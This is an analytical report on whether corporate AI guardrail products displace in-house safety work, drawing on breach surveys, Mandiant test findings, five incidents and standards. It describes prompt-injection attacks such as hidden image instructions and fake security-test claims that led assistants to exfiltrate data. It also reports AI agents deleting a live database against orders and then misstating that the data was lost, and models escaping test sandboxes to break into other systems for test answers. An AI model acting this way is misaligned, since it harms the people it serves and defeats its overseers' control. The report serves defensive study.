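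Unapproved AI, often called shadow AI, means AI tools that staff use without the company's permission. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, and ComplexDiscovery as a share of the sample. Respondents to the 2025 questionnaire reported whether their organisation had experienced such an incident, which supports ComplexDiscovery's reading. Either reading is a concern for companies that rely on a guardrail, because an employee who pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account usually bypasses the filter on the company's own assistant.

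The lower half of the table is weak evidence against displacement. The use of governance technology, approvals and audits all fell, while adversarial testing, which is mostly in-house work, rose slightly. If organisations were replacing their own checks with governance software, we might expect the use of governance technology to rise as approvals and audits fell. The evidence is weak because the samples differ and governance technology includes much besides filters.

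IBM also reports that more than half of the organisations plan to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach, an 88% increase on the previous year. Reactive purchases of this kind made no measurable difference in Kwon and Johnson's hospital study. Ponemon doesn't follow the organisations over time, so its data don't show what they do about permissions and testing a year later.

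The cost estimates don't show whether products complement in-house work or displace it either. In the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, breaches cost about $192,000 less than average both at organisations that trained their employees and at those with AI governance technology, and $184,000 less at those that tested their defences by attacking them. IBM calculated each difference separately, and nobody has published a comparison showing whether the technology saved as much at organisations that did no training or testing.

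### What a sample of breached organisations can show

About 126 organisations had an AI breach, of which 116 (92%) lacked proper access controls and 10 had them. In the whole sample, about 241 organisations (40%) had access controls and 361 did not. If both questions measured the same thing, 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI breach (10 of 241), compared with 32% of those without (116 of 361), which would look like strong evidence that access controls prevent AI breaches.

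However, an organisation that has just lost data through an AI system is likely to conclude in hindsight that its controls were not "proper". Suppose 40 of the 116 had some access controls before the breach and would have answered yes to the more general question. The AI breach rate would then be the same, 21%, with controls (50 of 241) and without them (76 of 361). Hindsight also made the card-industry finding about compliant victims hard to interpret.

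Recruiting only breached organisations causes a different distortion, in the opposite direction. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies have AI access controls and 1,000 don't, and the controls do nothing, so 20 companies in each group have an AI breach. The companies with controls are more careful in general, so only 80 of them have some other breach, compared with 180 of those without. Ponemon could recruit only from the 100 breached companies with controls and the 200 without. AI breaches would make up 20% of cases in the first group and 10% in the second, so the controls would seem to double the risk of an AI breach.

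IBM found the opposite pattern despite this distortion, which is a reason to think access controls help. But we can't tell from the data whether the distortion is larger or smaller than the effect of hindsight, so we can't estimate how much the controls help.

A sample like this is better suited to describing how AI breaches happen. The most common causes in 2026 were badly configured cloud services and compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, at 27% each. If organisations could name several causes, as they could in 2025, between 27% and 54% of the AI breaches involved at least one of the two. A filter would often have had nothing to check in these cases. A thief who steals the key to the retailer's order database can query it without going through the assistant. A compromised plug-in is a partial exception, because it might feed hostile text to the assistant, and a filter on tool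 results could catch some of that.

Prompt injection, the attack that many guardrail products are designed to stop, accounted for 17% of AI incidents in 2025, or about 13 organisations. In 2026, breaches involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.37 million for compromised interfaces and connected applications and $4.99 million for all breaches. If prompt injection was still 17% of the AI cases, the average is based on about 21 organisations, and one or two unusually expensive breaches could explain the difference. Still, the figures give companies some reason to care about hostile text as well as permissions, even if permissions fail more often.

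IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source AI and AI bought from vendors, and inferred that what matters is how a company manages a system once it is running. That may be true, but as with Trustwave's 63%, the comparison means little unless we know how many organisations used each kind.

Ponemon acknowledges that its sample isn't statistical, that it didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part were different, and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security. IBM also sells identity and access products, as ComplexDiscovery points out, so IBM benefits from a finding that companies lack them. The 92% figure may still be right for these 126 or so organisations, but it doesn't generalise to all companies.

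The survey does not report how many companies use guardrails. The closest figure is in the 2025 edition, which reports that 16% used "AI security tools", a category that could include prompt filters, scanners for malicious models or something else.

### What Mandiant's investigators and testers found

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins and, at clients' request, attacks their systems to find weaknesses. It has published two reports on AI this year. The March report, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), draws on assessments, threat-modelling exercises and simulated attacks at client companies during 2025.

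The consultants often found basic security work missing from AI projects. Companies generally had no record of how their AI applications, hardware and networks were connected. Standard security scanners often missed AI components. AI assistants also exposed old mistakes in file permissions, because a badly protected salary spreadsheet is much easier to find once anyone can ask a chatbot about it. Companies eager to deploy often skipped or postponed threat modelling.

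A lack of in-house work from the start explains Mandiant's observations at least as well as displacement does. Displacement might still be the cause if the companies postponed the work because they had bought protection, but Mandiant doesn't report what they had bought.

When companies did think about threats, they sometimes chose the wrong ones. The leaders of one company told its security team to prevent model theft and training data poisoning, but the application used another firm's model, so the company had no model or training data to protect. Elsewhere, Mandiant found a product that stored chatbot conversations in the user's browser history, where anyone with access to the computer might read them. Tracing where the data went would probably have exposed both mistakes in an afternoon.

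Mandiant gives no count of how often the weak point was permissions rather than text. The March edition describes seven kinds of weakness from Mandiant's simulated attacks, which fall roughly into two groups. Two concerned what the model would accept or reveal. In one test, an instruction hidden in a one-pixel image took effect without anyone being able to notice it, and in another, an agent listed its internal tools when the testers asked. The other five involved a missing permission check or an ordinary software flaw. Mandiant presumably chose these examples because they were instructive, so five in seven is not an estimate of how often such flaws occur.

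Several of the examples also don't fit the division between text and permissions, because the testers used text to reach a flaw elsewhere. Some chatbots that looked up order numbers were vulnerable to SQL injection, the programming error that the council-approved PCI scanners missed. The testers used it to retrieve records from the order system. The retailer's refund assistant could easily have the same flaw. A filter might recognise database commands in a customer's message, but a developer can remove the flaw completely by changing how the lookup handles its input.

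In another test, Mandiant changed a user ID and was able to save a hostile instruction in someone else's profile. Every time that person logged in, the AI agent emailed private data to the testers. A working permission check would have stopped the testers from saving the instruction. A filter that scanned stored profiles might have caught it afterward.

The most awkward example for buyers of filters involved a chatbot that cleaned up a hostile input before displaying it in the conversation but left the original in the application's log. When testers asked the chatbot to summarise the log, the software loaded the original into a hidden browser and gave them access to other cloud systems. The screen on the conversation had worked, but the same text caused the damage through the log, a route nobody had thought to check.

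In *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Mandiant's testers found bad file permissions and inadequate access controls alongside prompt injection. The testers told one company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a key to an account they controlled on GitHub, a site for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant copied sensitive code into the testers' account. A filter might have flagged the claim about a security test, but a rule limiting the assistant to the company's own GitHub accounts would have blocked the transfer even if the filter had missed it.

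Mandiant recommends screening prompts and responses as one layer of defense among several, and treats the hidden image's success as a possible sign that this layer was missing. Google, which owns Mandiant, sells a screening product called Model Armor, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation. That interest less easily explains Mandiant's emphasis on permissions and inventories.

Most of these findings are about what could happen. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the vast majority of actual intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

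### Five cases

Individual cases can show what the surveys leave out, including what failed, whether a filter was in place, whether any filter could have detected the problem, and which in-house step would have caught it.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a customer could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

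Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before or around the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The failure is still a good example because the retailer's assistant could promise refunds for 60 days in the same way. A content filter would not have flagged a polite answer about fares. A grounding check could have caught the error only if someone had given it the correct policy page. A tester would have had a good chance of finding the error by asking the chatbot ten questions about refunds and comparing the answers with the website.

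**Samsung.** In spring 2023, the Korean business press reported three leaks at Samsung's chip division within about three weeks of the division allowing staff to use ChatGPT. Two employees pasted in confidential source code, one to fix an error and the other to improve the program. A third submitted a transcript of an internal meeting to produce minutes. Samsung had already warned staff about confidential information. After the leaks, it capped the length of prompts, and it later banned such tools on company devices.

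The Samsung incident is the best case for buying a filter. Products that inspect outgoing text can recognise source code fairly easily, though a meeting transcript with no obvious markings would be harder. But Samsung could also have addressed the problem in-house by deciding which data staff could use before opening access, and by giving them a version of the tool that kept the data under the company's control. The warning was also in-house work, and it evidently wasn't enough.

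**McDonald's.** In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a hiring site that the software firm Paradox.ai runs and many McDonald's restaurants use. A chatbot called Olivia interviews applicants on the site. According to *Wired*, the researchers first tried prompt injection, which failed. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and got into a test account using "123456" as both username and password. From there, they could read other applicants' chats and contact details by changing the applicant ID number in a web request. The ID numbers went up to about 64 million. Paradox.ai said that the researchers had viewed only a handful of records and that nobody had used the test account since 2019.

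No guardrail on Olivia's conversations could have helped, because the researchers retrieved the data without asking Olivia anything. Closing unused accounts would have blocked this route, and checking that each user could open only their own records would have fixed the underlying flaw. McDonald's publicly blamed its supplier. A restaurant chain that buys a complete hiring assistant may well assume that the supplier tests it, but public reports don't show what testing McDonald's did itself, or whether it did more before buying McHire.

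In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

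A text filter would have had little evidence that the command was dangerous. By the agent's own account, which may be unreliable, it had run a standard command for updating a database's structure. Developers use that command routinely, and it is harmless on a test copy. A checker on the agent's actions could have blocked it if someone had configured the checker with which database was live and the fact that changes were forbidden. But once someone has recorded that information, it is simpler to withhold the live database's password from the agent.

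In its September edition, Mandiant (2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed company that sells software as an online service. An attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, which recommended an outside software package that the attacker had poisoned. Once installed, the package stole login tokens and released the self-copying Shai-Hulud worm into about 100 of the company's code repositories. The worm collected passwords and keys and sent out the company's source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, and a second employee's machine became infected after downloading it.

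Coding assistants are meant to recommend packages, so a filter that checked only the wording would almost certainly have passed this recommendation. Mandiant advises checking every recommended package against an approved list and a cryptographic fingerprint, keeping long-lived keys where the assistant's extensions can't read them, and routing downloads through an internal store. A company could buy software for all of this, but its own engineers would have to decide which packages belong on the list.

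| Case | What failed | Was a filter in place? | Could a filter have seen it? | In-house step that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Chatbot misstated the refund policy | Not recorded | Only by comparing the answer with the correct policy | Testing answers against the published rules |
| Samsung, 2023 | Staff pasted secrets into an outside chatbot | No reported filter for code | Yes for source code, less reliably for the transcript | Approved tools and data rules before opening access |
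| McDonald's, 2025 | Default password, and no check on who could open which record | Not recorded | No | Closing old accounts and testing permissions |
| Replit, 2025 | Agent could delete live data | Not recorded | Only a check on actions that knew which database was live | Keeping live data out of the agent's reach |
| Software provider, 2026 | Assistant recommended a poisoned package | Not recorded | Only by checking the package itself | Approved package list and isolated keys |

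The in-house steps look easier in hindsight than they would have before the incident, when a company with limited staff had to choose among hundreds of possible tests. Still, a basic review of accounts, permissions and policy answers would have had a reasonable chance of finding the problem in the Air Canada, McDonald's and Replit cases, because each involved something such a review normally covers. The poisoned package case is less clear, because maintaining an approved list of packages slows developers down every week and many competent companies don't do it.

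An ordinary content filter clearly could have helped in one of the five cases. A more specialised checker could have helped in three others if the company had given it the right information. These are famous or instructive cases rather than a random sample, so the poor record of filters here may not be typical. Attackers have also bypassed or manipulated AI security filters that companies had in place.

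### Agents that escaped their tests

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 involved the companies that develop the models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed one. Another case became public in September, in which an OpenAI agent working on a research task broke into a national healthcare database in Australia (O'Flaherty, *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, 2026).

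These incidents are only a rough guide to what happens at companies that deploy language models. The developers were mostly testing how well their models could attack computers, which a retailer has no reason to do, and they hadn't bought vendor protection that might have displaced their own safety work. But TechTarget notes that several of the models got out through an unintended opening, such as an internet connection or a configuration error. O'Flaherty adds that monitoring and controls were lacking in every documented case. If specialist laboratories make configuration errors around systems they know to be dangerous, an ordinary company with a refund assistant will probably make them too, and a filter on customer emails will not detect those errors.

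### What incident reports leave out

Four of the five cases have no public record of whether a guardrail was in place, and in Samsung's case the answer can only be inferred from press accounts. This is the main gap in the evidence. To find displacement, a researcher would need to know what the company bought, when, and what its staff stopped doing afterwards. Incident reports rarely include even what the company bought. Companies have little reason to disclose it, since admitting they had no filter looks careless and admitting they had one invites questions about why it didn't work, and vendors don't gain from the disclosure either.

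Incident reports also leave out the incidents that filters prevent, the same bias as in Le Jeune and colleagues' collection of public failures. Suppose a company faces 100 potential incidents, a filter could in principle catch 60 of them, and it stops 70% of those 60. The company then suffers 18 incidents that the filter could have caught and 40 that it could not. Someone who read only the incident reports would conclude that filters could not catch 69% of potential incidents, when the true figure was 40%.

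This also affects the suggestion that a company estimate its filterable share of risk by sorting its past incidents. If it had a filter at the time, it should first divide its count of filterable incidents by the share the filter lets through. Here, 18 divided by 0.3 gives the original 60. The correction works only if the company knows its filter's detection rate on its own traffic.

The bias from missed incidents is more troubling because displacement itself can make the record look better. A company that stops investigating alerts will discover fewer incidents. In the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, organisations' own security teams and tools found 50% of breaches, outsiders found 31%, and the attackers themselves revealed 19%. If a company let its monitoring lapse and nobody else noticed the breaches its team would have found, its recorded breaches would halve. Its managers could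 reasonably but wrongly attribute the drop to the filter they had just bought. One of the Anthropic incidents went undetected for months at a company that builds these models.

Chance has a good deal to do with which incidents become public. The tribunal heard about Air Canada's chatbot because one passenger pursued a claim for a few hundred dollars. Other customers may have received the same wrong answer and given up. Lemkin was already posting daily to a large audience when the database was deleted. If the same thing had happened to an employee working alone, the company would probably have restored the data and told nobody.

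The surveys exclude many of these events by design. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that breaches in IBM's 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records. The McHire flaw exposed far more records than that, and the Replit deletion affected slightly fewer, about 2,400, none of them known to have been stolen. Air Canada's chatbot lost no records. Wrong refund promises like the one it made may be the most common way for a customer-service assistant to cost its owner money, but a study of data breaches would not include them.

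*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarises ten voluntary practices that the US standards agency NIST and two security agencies, CISA and the NSA, published in October 2026. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. To help study displacement, an incident form would need only a few more entries: which filters the company had and since when, whether they were set to block or only to record, whether the harmful material passed through them, whether they flagged it, and the dates of the last few permission reviews and tests.

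The dates of the safety reviews, the filter purchase and the incident would matter most. If a retailer reviewed its payment tool every quarter, bought a filter in March, and then did no more reviews before a fraud in December, an investigator would have good reason to ask why the reviews stopped. One such case could have an innocent explanation, such as an engineer leaving in April, but a hundred would be much harder to explain that way, especially if similar companies without a filter had kept up their reviews over the same months.

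## What companies do after buying, and what the purchase counts for

No published study appears to have measured a company's own AI safety work before and after it bought a guardrail product, or compared buyers with non-buyers. The claims that guardrails displace this work and that they lead companies to do more of it are therefore both still hypotheses.

Research methods in this field help explain the gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build or manage AI at companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments. Most looked at older predictive systems, not generative AI. An interviewer can learn that a team has a filter and worries about testing, but few people remember how many permissions they reviewed in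 the quarter before a purchase.

### Surveys that come close

The survey that comes closest to answering this question, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), covers only Microsoft, where four of the six researchers worked. They interviewed 26 employees who worked on products that use language models, then emailed a questionnaire to 12,878 others asking whether they had tried various practices and found them useful. They received 332 replies, of which 182 covered language models.

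| Practice | Share who had tried it |
|---|---|
| Team standards for evaluating the model | 48.7% |
| Extensive guardrails | 44.2% |
| Comparing two versions on live users | 36.7% |
| Automatic alerts when something goes wrong | 36.4% |
| Having data scientists write tests | 33.5% |
| Evaluations that run on a schedule | 29.6% |

The paper doesn't report how many people used both guardrails and scheduled evaluations. If the two percentages have the same base, the published totals allow anything between two extremes. If everyone who ran scheduled evaluations also had guardrails, then 67% of guardrail users ran them and nobody else did, which would suggest that the two are complements. If no guardrail user ran them, then 53% of the others did, which would look like severe displacement. Anyone with the original answers could calculate the overlap in a few minutes, although people who had "tried"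 a practice may have since dropped it.

IBM's 2025 and 2026 surveys of breached organisations report how many used AI governance technology and how many did adversarial testing, but not how many did both.

In a more recent study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) surveyed 303 people in product management roles, just over half of them in the United States, and interviewed 25 product managers. (The "guardrails" in the title are the managers, who see themselves as upholding rules that their superiors set.) When asked to tick what they had done to use generative AI responsibly, only 14.2% of respondents ticked adversarial testing or red teaming, 25.4% ticked audits of the tools, and 19.8% reported doing nothing. The list didn't include buying or configuring a filter.

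Those figures are less alarming than they look, because the survey was open to anyone who used generative AI in their everyday work, and nearly a quarter of respondents worked in product marketing. People who draft adverts with a chatbot have little reason to test it with attacks beforehand.

The survey also suggests that a proper comparison of guardrail buyers and non-buyers would have to account for whether a company has an AI policy. Respondents whose employer had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, though that figure is imprecise because only about 43 people had done any. A company that writes an AI policy probably also buys filters, so buyers could test more than non-buyers even if buying guardrails had no effect on testing.

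### What people say about protection they didn't build

Microsoft maintains a central framework of guardrails that sets uniform standards for its products and, Nahar and colleagues report, reduces the work each team has to do. This is displacement, but mostly the harmless kind, like retiring a home-made card-number detector. The guardrails were sometimes too sensitive, however, and one employee admitted that the team didn't understand how sensitive they were. The team had learned from user feedback, including a public blog post, that a feature was blocking too much, and someone on the team still had to work out the right setting.

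Nahar and colleagues also warn of an occasional false sense of security. One interviewee counted three guardrails: the model's own training, a written instruction to answer politely and avoid legal or medical questions, and a filter on inputs and outputs. The researchers consider only the filter a real guardrail. That seems slightly harsh, because training does make a model refuse many harmful requests. But the training and the written instruction both depend on how the same model responds, so a single injected instruction may defeat both.

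Another employee, after describing the guardrails, saw no risk that generated content could disrupt the engineering system. This apparently met one of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, that protection must change how risky the work feels. Yet every team interviewed released new features in stages, starting with small groups inside the company, because this was standard practice at Microsoft. That fits another of Hedlund's conditions, that people can only become less careful where they are free to. One team discovered at the first stage that its feature "was not good". The interviews can't rule out that teams did less testing within each stage once they had guardrails, because nobody recorded how much they did before.

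Security staff often don't follow their own advice about using language models. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 about using these models at work. Nearly all mentioned letting the model look up trusted documents, which should reduce invented answers, but only one reported doing it. Several proposed training a model further on their own data, but none had done so. Many recommended hosting models in-house to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their security work. A survey that asked companies which safeguards they favour would therefore overstate how much they use them.

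Two remarks in these interviews, which weren't about purchased guardrails, bear on what happens after a purchase. One engineer said that many customers had bought security products that were badly configured or never deployed. An unused filter can still displace work if people elsewhere in the company believe it is running. A manager said checking might fade as people find that a model works, "skip the review, because it's easier", and then skip it again until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. The researchers classify this as the manager's expectation, not something that had happened, though a few participants did admit that they don't always verify what a model tells them.

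People may also assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they found through their own contacts. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith", and participants felt that even a site visit couldn't fully confirm compliance. Non-technical staff tended to hold the supplier or the compliance department responsible, while technical staff talked about weaknesses in the system. A product manager in Smith and colleagues' study similarly trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. If this pattern holds for guardrails, displacement should be more likely when a marketing department buys an assistant and its filter together than when a security team chooses the filter.

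Some evidence points the other way. Deng and colleagues found that since 2023 companies have used free toolkits for checking whether a model treats groups fairly more often, and have also set up more regular testing of their own. Practitioners said the toolkits made the work easier to start. The comparison with guardrails is loose, because a toolkit helps people run tests, while a guardrail works whether or not anyone tests anything. Toolkits also gave some teams false comfort. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, many practitioners ran every available fairness measure without understanding them, then used selected results to justify the model.

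The most common complaint in the review, mentioned in more than 120 of its 161 studies, is that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Much of the work that seems to be missing at companies with guardrail products was therefore probably missing before they bought them.

### "Managing appearances"

Some critics argue that buyers mistake a guardrail product for a safety programme. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski write that a company whose safety strategy consists only of guardrails "may just be managing appearances".

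Engineers can't make a general-purpose model perfectly safe before a launch date, but they can add a filter quickly, update it without retraining the model, and use it across many products. The filter then becomes the main protection when it should be a backup. Because it runs on every request, it has to be fast and use little compute, so it checks for general categories such as threats and hate speech. Legal liability, however, usually depends on context. A chatbot might give plausible but wrong financial advice, or treat one group of applicants worse than another, without using any word a filter would block.

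The technical half of this argument is consistent with the tests on real failures, though it is somewhat unfair to newer products that reason over an agent's earlier steps. Burt and colleagues give no data for the half about behaviour, such as how many companies stop at guardrails or whether those companies would have done more without them. All three work at Luminos.AI, which sells software for assessing the legal risks of AI systems, so they gain if readers conclude that they need more assessment.

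They also point out that red teams, the usual alternative, concentrate on malicious inputs and so miss most of the problems that arise when ordinary customers use a system as intended. A retailer that hired a red team to test its refund assistant might learn a lot about hidden instructions but never discover that the assistant quotes last year's refund policy.

Burt and colleagues suggest that legal and governance staff ask what the guardrails don't cover, how consistent they are, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail. The last question is probably the most revealing. A well-run retailer might answer that its payment tool refuses any refund above $500. If nobody has an answer, the company has only the filter to stop fraudulent refunds.

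*Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025), by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, similarly warns that relying only on keyword lists, prompt filters or a vendor's guardrails creates a false sense of security. It borrows a more useful idea from the software developer Simon Willison, who calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an AI agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out.

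The refund assistant has all three, since it reads the order database, receives emails from strangers and writes replies. A filter leaves this combination in place and is meant to detect attempts to exploit it. The retailer could also weaken the combination by letting the assistant send order details only to the address on the order. A hidden instruction to forward someone else's details to a fraudster would then fail even if the filter missed it.

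Palo Alto Networks recommends such changes, including removing unnecessary permissions and keeping people involved, then advertises its own platform for scanning models, testing them and managing permissions. The company also sells filtering, so it objects only to buying a filter and nothing else. A customer who follows the advice by buying the wider platform could make the same mistake at greater expense. Automated testing may show that the payment tool accepts any amount, but somebody at the retailer still has to set a limit and enforce it.

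### Buying without specialists

A small company is more often choosing between a filter and nothing than between a filter alone and a filter plus a serious in-house programme, which is the comparison critics usually make. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents named a lack of resources or tools as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 39% named a lack of training. Deng and colleagues report that startups find it harder than large technology companies do to support responsible AI work, because they are trying to survive.

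In the earlier example of a retailer losing $100,000 a year, a filter saved $28,000 but didn't reduce the $60,000 lost to other risks. A security engineer who halved all the losses would save $50,000, which in many places wouldn't cover the salary. If the filter costs a few thousand dollars, the retailer should buy it and not hire the engineer. It could then spend two days capping refunds, restricting where replies can go and checking the assistant's answers against the shop's policy. That work would be well worth the time even if it removed only a fifth of the other losses, because it would save another $12,000 a year.

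Such a company has no in-house work to displace when it buys, but the purchase could displace work later. Suppose that after three years it has ten times as many customers and wants the assistant to change delivery addresses as well as issue refunds. It now needs someone to think about permissions, but a manager may object that the company already has a guardrail. If that objection prevails, the purchase will have prevented in-house work from starting. A study that measured effort just before and just after the purchase would record zero both times and miss this effect. The retailer could guard against it by deciding, when it buys the filter, to require a fresh review of every new tool for the assistant.

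### What vendors' terms require

In-house work could also fall if a customer, auditor or regulator accepted a filter in its place. PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, allowed companies to use a web application firewall instead of one kind of website assessment. None of the main documents on AI contains a comparable provision.

Cloud vendors make customers responsible for testing. The 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services has separate requirements for input and output controls, including content filters, and for thorough testing of the application. Turning on the filter meets only one of them. AWS's Responsible AI Policy requires customers who use its AI for consequential decisions to evaluate the risks of their own use and add suitable testing and human oversight.

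Vendors benefit from such terms, which make it harder to blame them when an assistant causes harm. The terms do assign the testing to the party able to do it, since AWS doesn't know the retailer's refund policy. But they probably do little to get customers to test. A retailer can accept them with a click, and one that never ran a test might discover that it had broken them only after something went wrong.

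### The 2026 OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose lists of common security risks many developers use as a starting point. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP published the third version of its list for language model applications on 4 August 2026, with prompt injection again in first place.

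The biggest change for this subject is the rise of "excessive agency" from sixth place to third, which Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted...*. The term covers AI systems with more power to act than their job requires, such as a refund assistant with no spending limit. According to Cyber Security News, the new edition's design philosophy is that developers should stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and instead harden the application around it so that a fooled model can do little damage.

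Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* ranks all ten risks and mentions guardrails as one example of a mitigation. A text filter could directly help with perhaps four of them: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, misinformation, and exposure of hidden context, such as the developer's instructions to the model. It might catch some cases of a fifth, improper output handling, where an application passes the model's text to another program without checking it, but that flaw is properly fixed in the application's code. A filter would do little about excessive agency, compromised suppliers, poisoned data, runaway consumption of computing resources, or weaknesses in the databases that supply the model with documents.

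The order of the list is a poor guide to where losses occur. Cyber Security News reports that the project team collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, but gave the incident data a weight of only about 25%. A vote among practitioners supplied the other 75%. If each risk were scored from 0 to 1 on both measures, a risk with a perfect vote and no recorded incidents would score 0.75, while one with the most incidents and a vote of 0.6 would score 0.70. This weighting may explain how prompt injection stays first despite relatively few recorded incidents. The voters could still be right, since victims may not notice or report injections, but the ranking alone is not a reason for a retailer to buy an injection filter before fixing its permissions.

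OWASP's list is also voluntary guidance. Companies can't be certified against it, so a filter has no official status under it, though a vendor or customer could still treat the ten items as a checklist.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people, choose controls, justify those choices in writing, and keep checking whether the arrangements work. A filter can be one of those controls, but it can't replace the risk assessment, which is supposed to show why the company needs a filter and what else it needs.

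In principle, certification should strengthen in-house work, because a retailer preparing for it would have to do something close to the threat modelling in the refund example. But the standard mostly governs the process and doesn't set a detection rate or a limit on refunds. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a customer relying on it should check that it includes the assistant. Target's card-security certificate, for example, didn't cover the billing system that the attackers probably used.

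McCormack and colleagues' interviewees had doubts about certification in general. Two said auditors faced financial pressure to approve a company's compliance, and three thought ISO standards were no longer sufficient without automated, real-time checks. Participants described discussions between companies and auditors before the official report, which gave the company a chance to influence the findings. Their examples came largely from ISO 27001, the older information security standard, and a few people's experiences can't establish how common the problem is. However, the firms that scan merchants' websites for card security face the same conflict of interest.

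### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or judging creditworthiness. Article 26 requires these deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A guardrail could supply some of the logs and alerts, but the deployer would still need a competent person to read them.

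These duties don't apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The retailer's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 26 wouldn't require anyone to oversee it. The rule most likely to affect it, which has applied since August 2026, requires the company that provides a chatbot to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A filter doesn't help meet that requirement. A hiring assistant like the one at McDonald's would probably count as high-risk if a European employer used it to evaluate applicants.

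Some companies misunderstand how the Act divides responsibility. Three of McCormack and colleagues' 15 interviewees saw the AI provider or product developer as accountable for the system, and five described confusion about the Act's effects. The provider carries the main responsibility for a high-risk system, but the deployer has its own duties and can't transfer them by buying a filter. A company that builds such a system under its own name may also be the provider, and would then have to test the system before putting it into use.

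Ordinary liability law applies to low-risk assistants too. The tribunal in the Air Canada case asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A filter might count as some evidence of care, but a company would have a stronger case if it could also show that someone had checked the chatbot's answers against the company's policies.

Courts and auditors could still come to give filters more credit than these documents do. Deng and colleagues describe legal research on how vague anti-discrimination rules led companies to set up formal procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of diligence even when the companies' practices hadn't changed. They think something similar may already be emerging in responsible AI work. If auditors began to accept a guardrail licence without asking for test results, companies that had been testing mainly to satisfy auditors would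 have a reason to stop.
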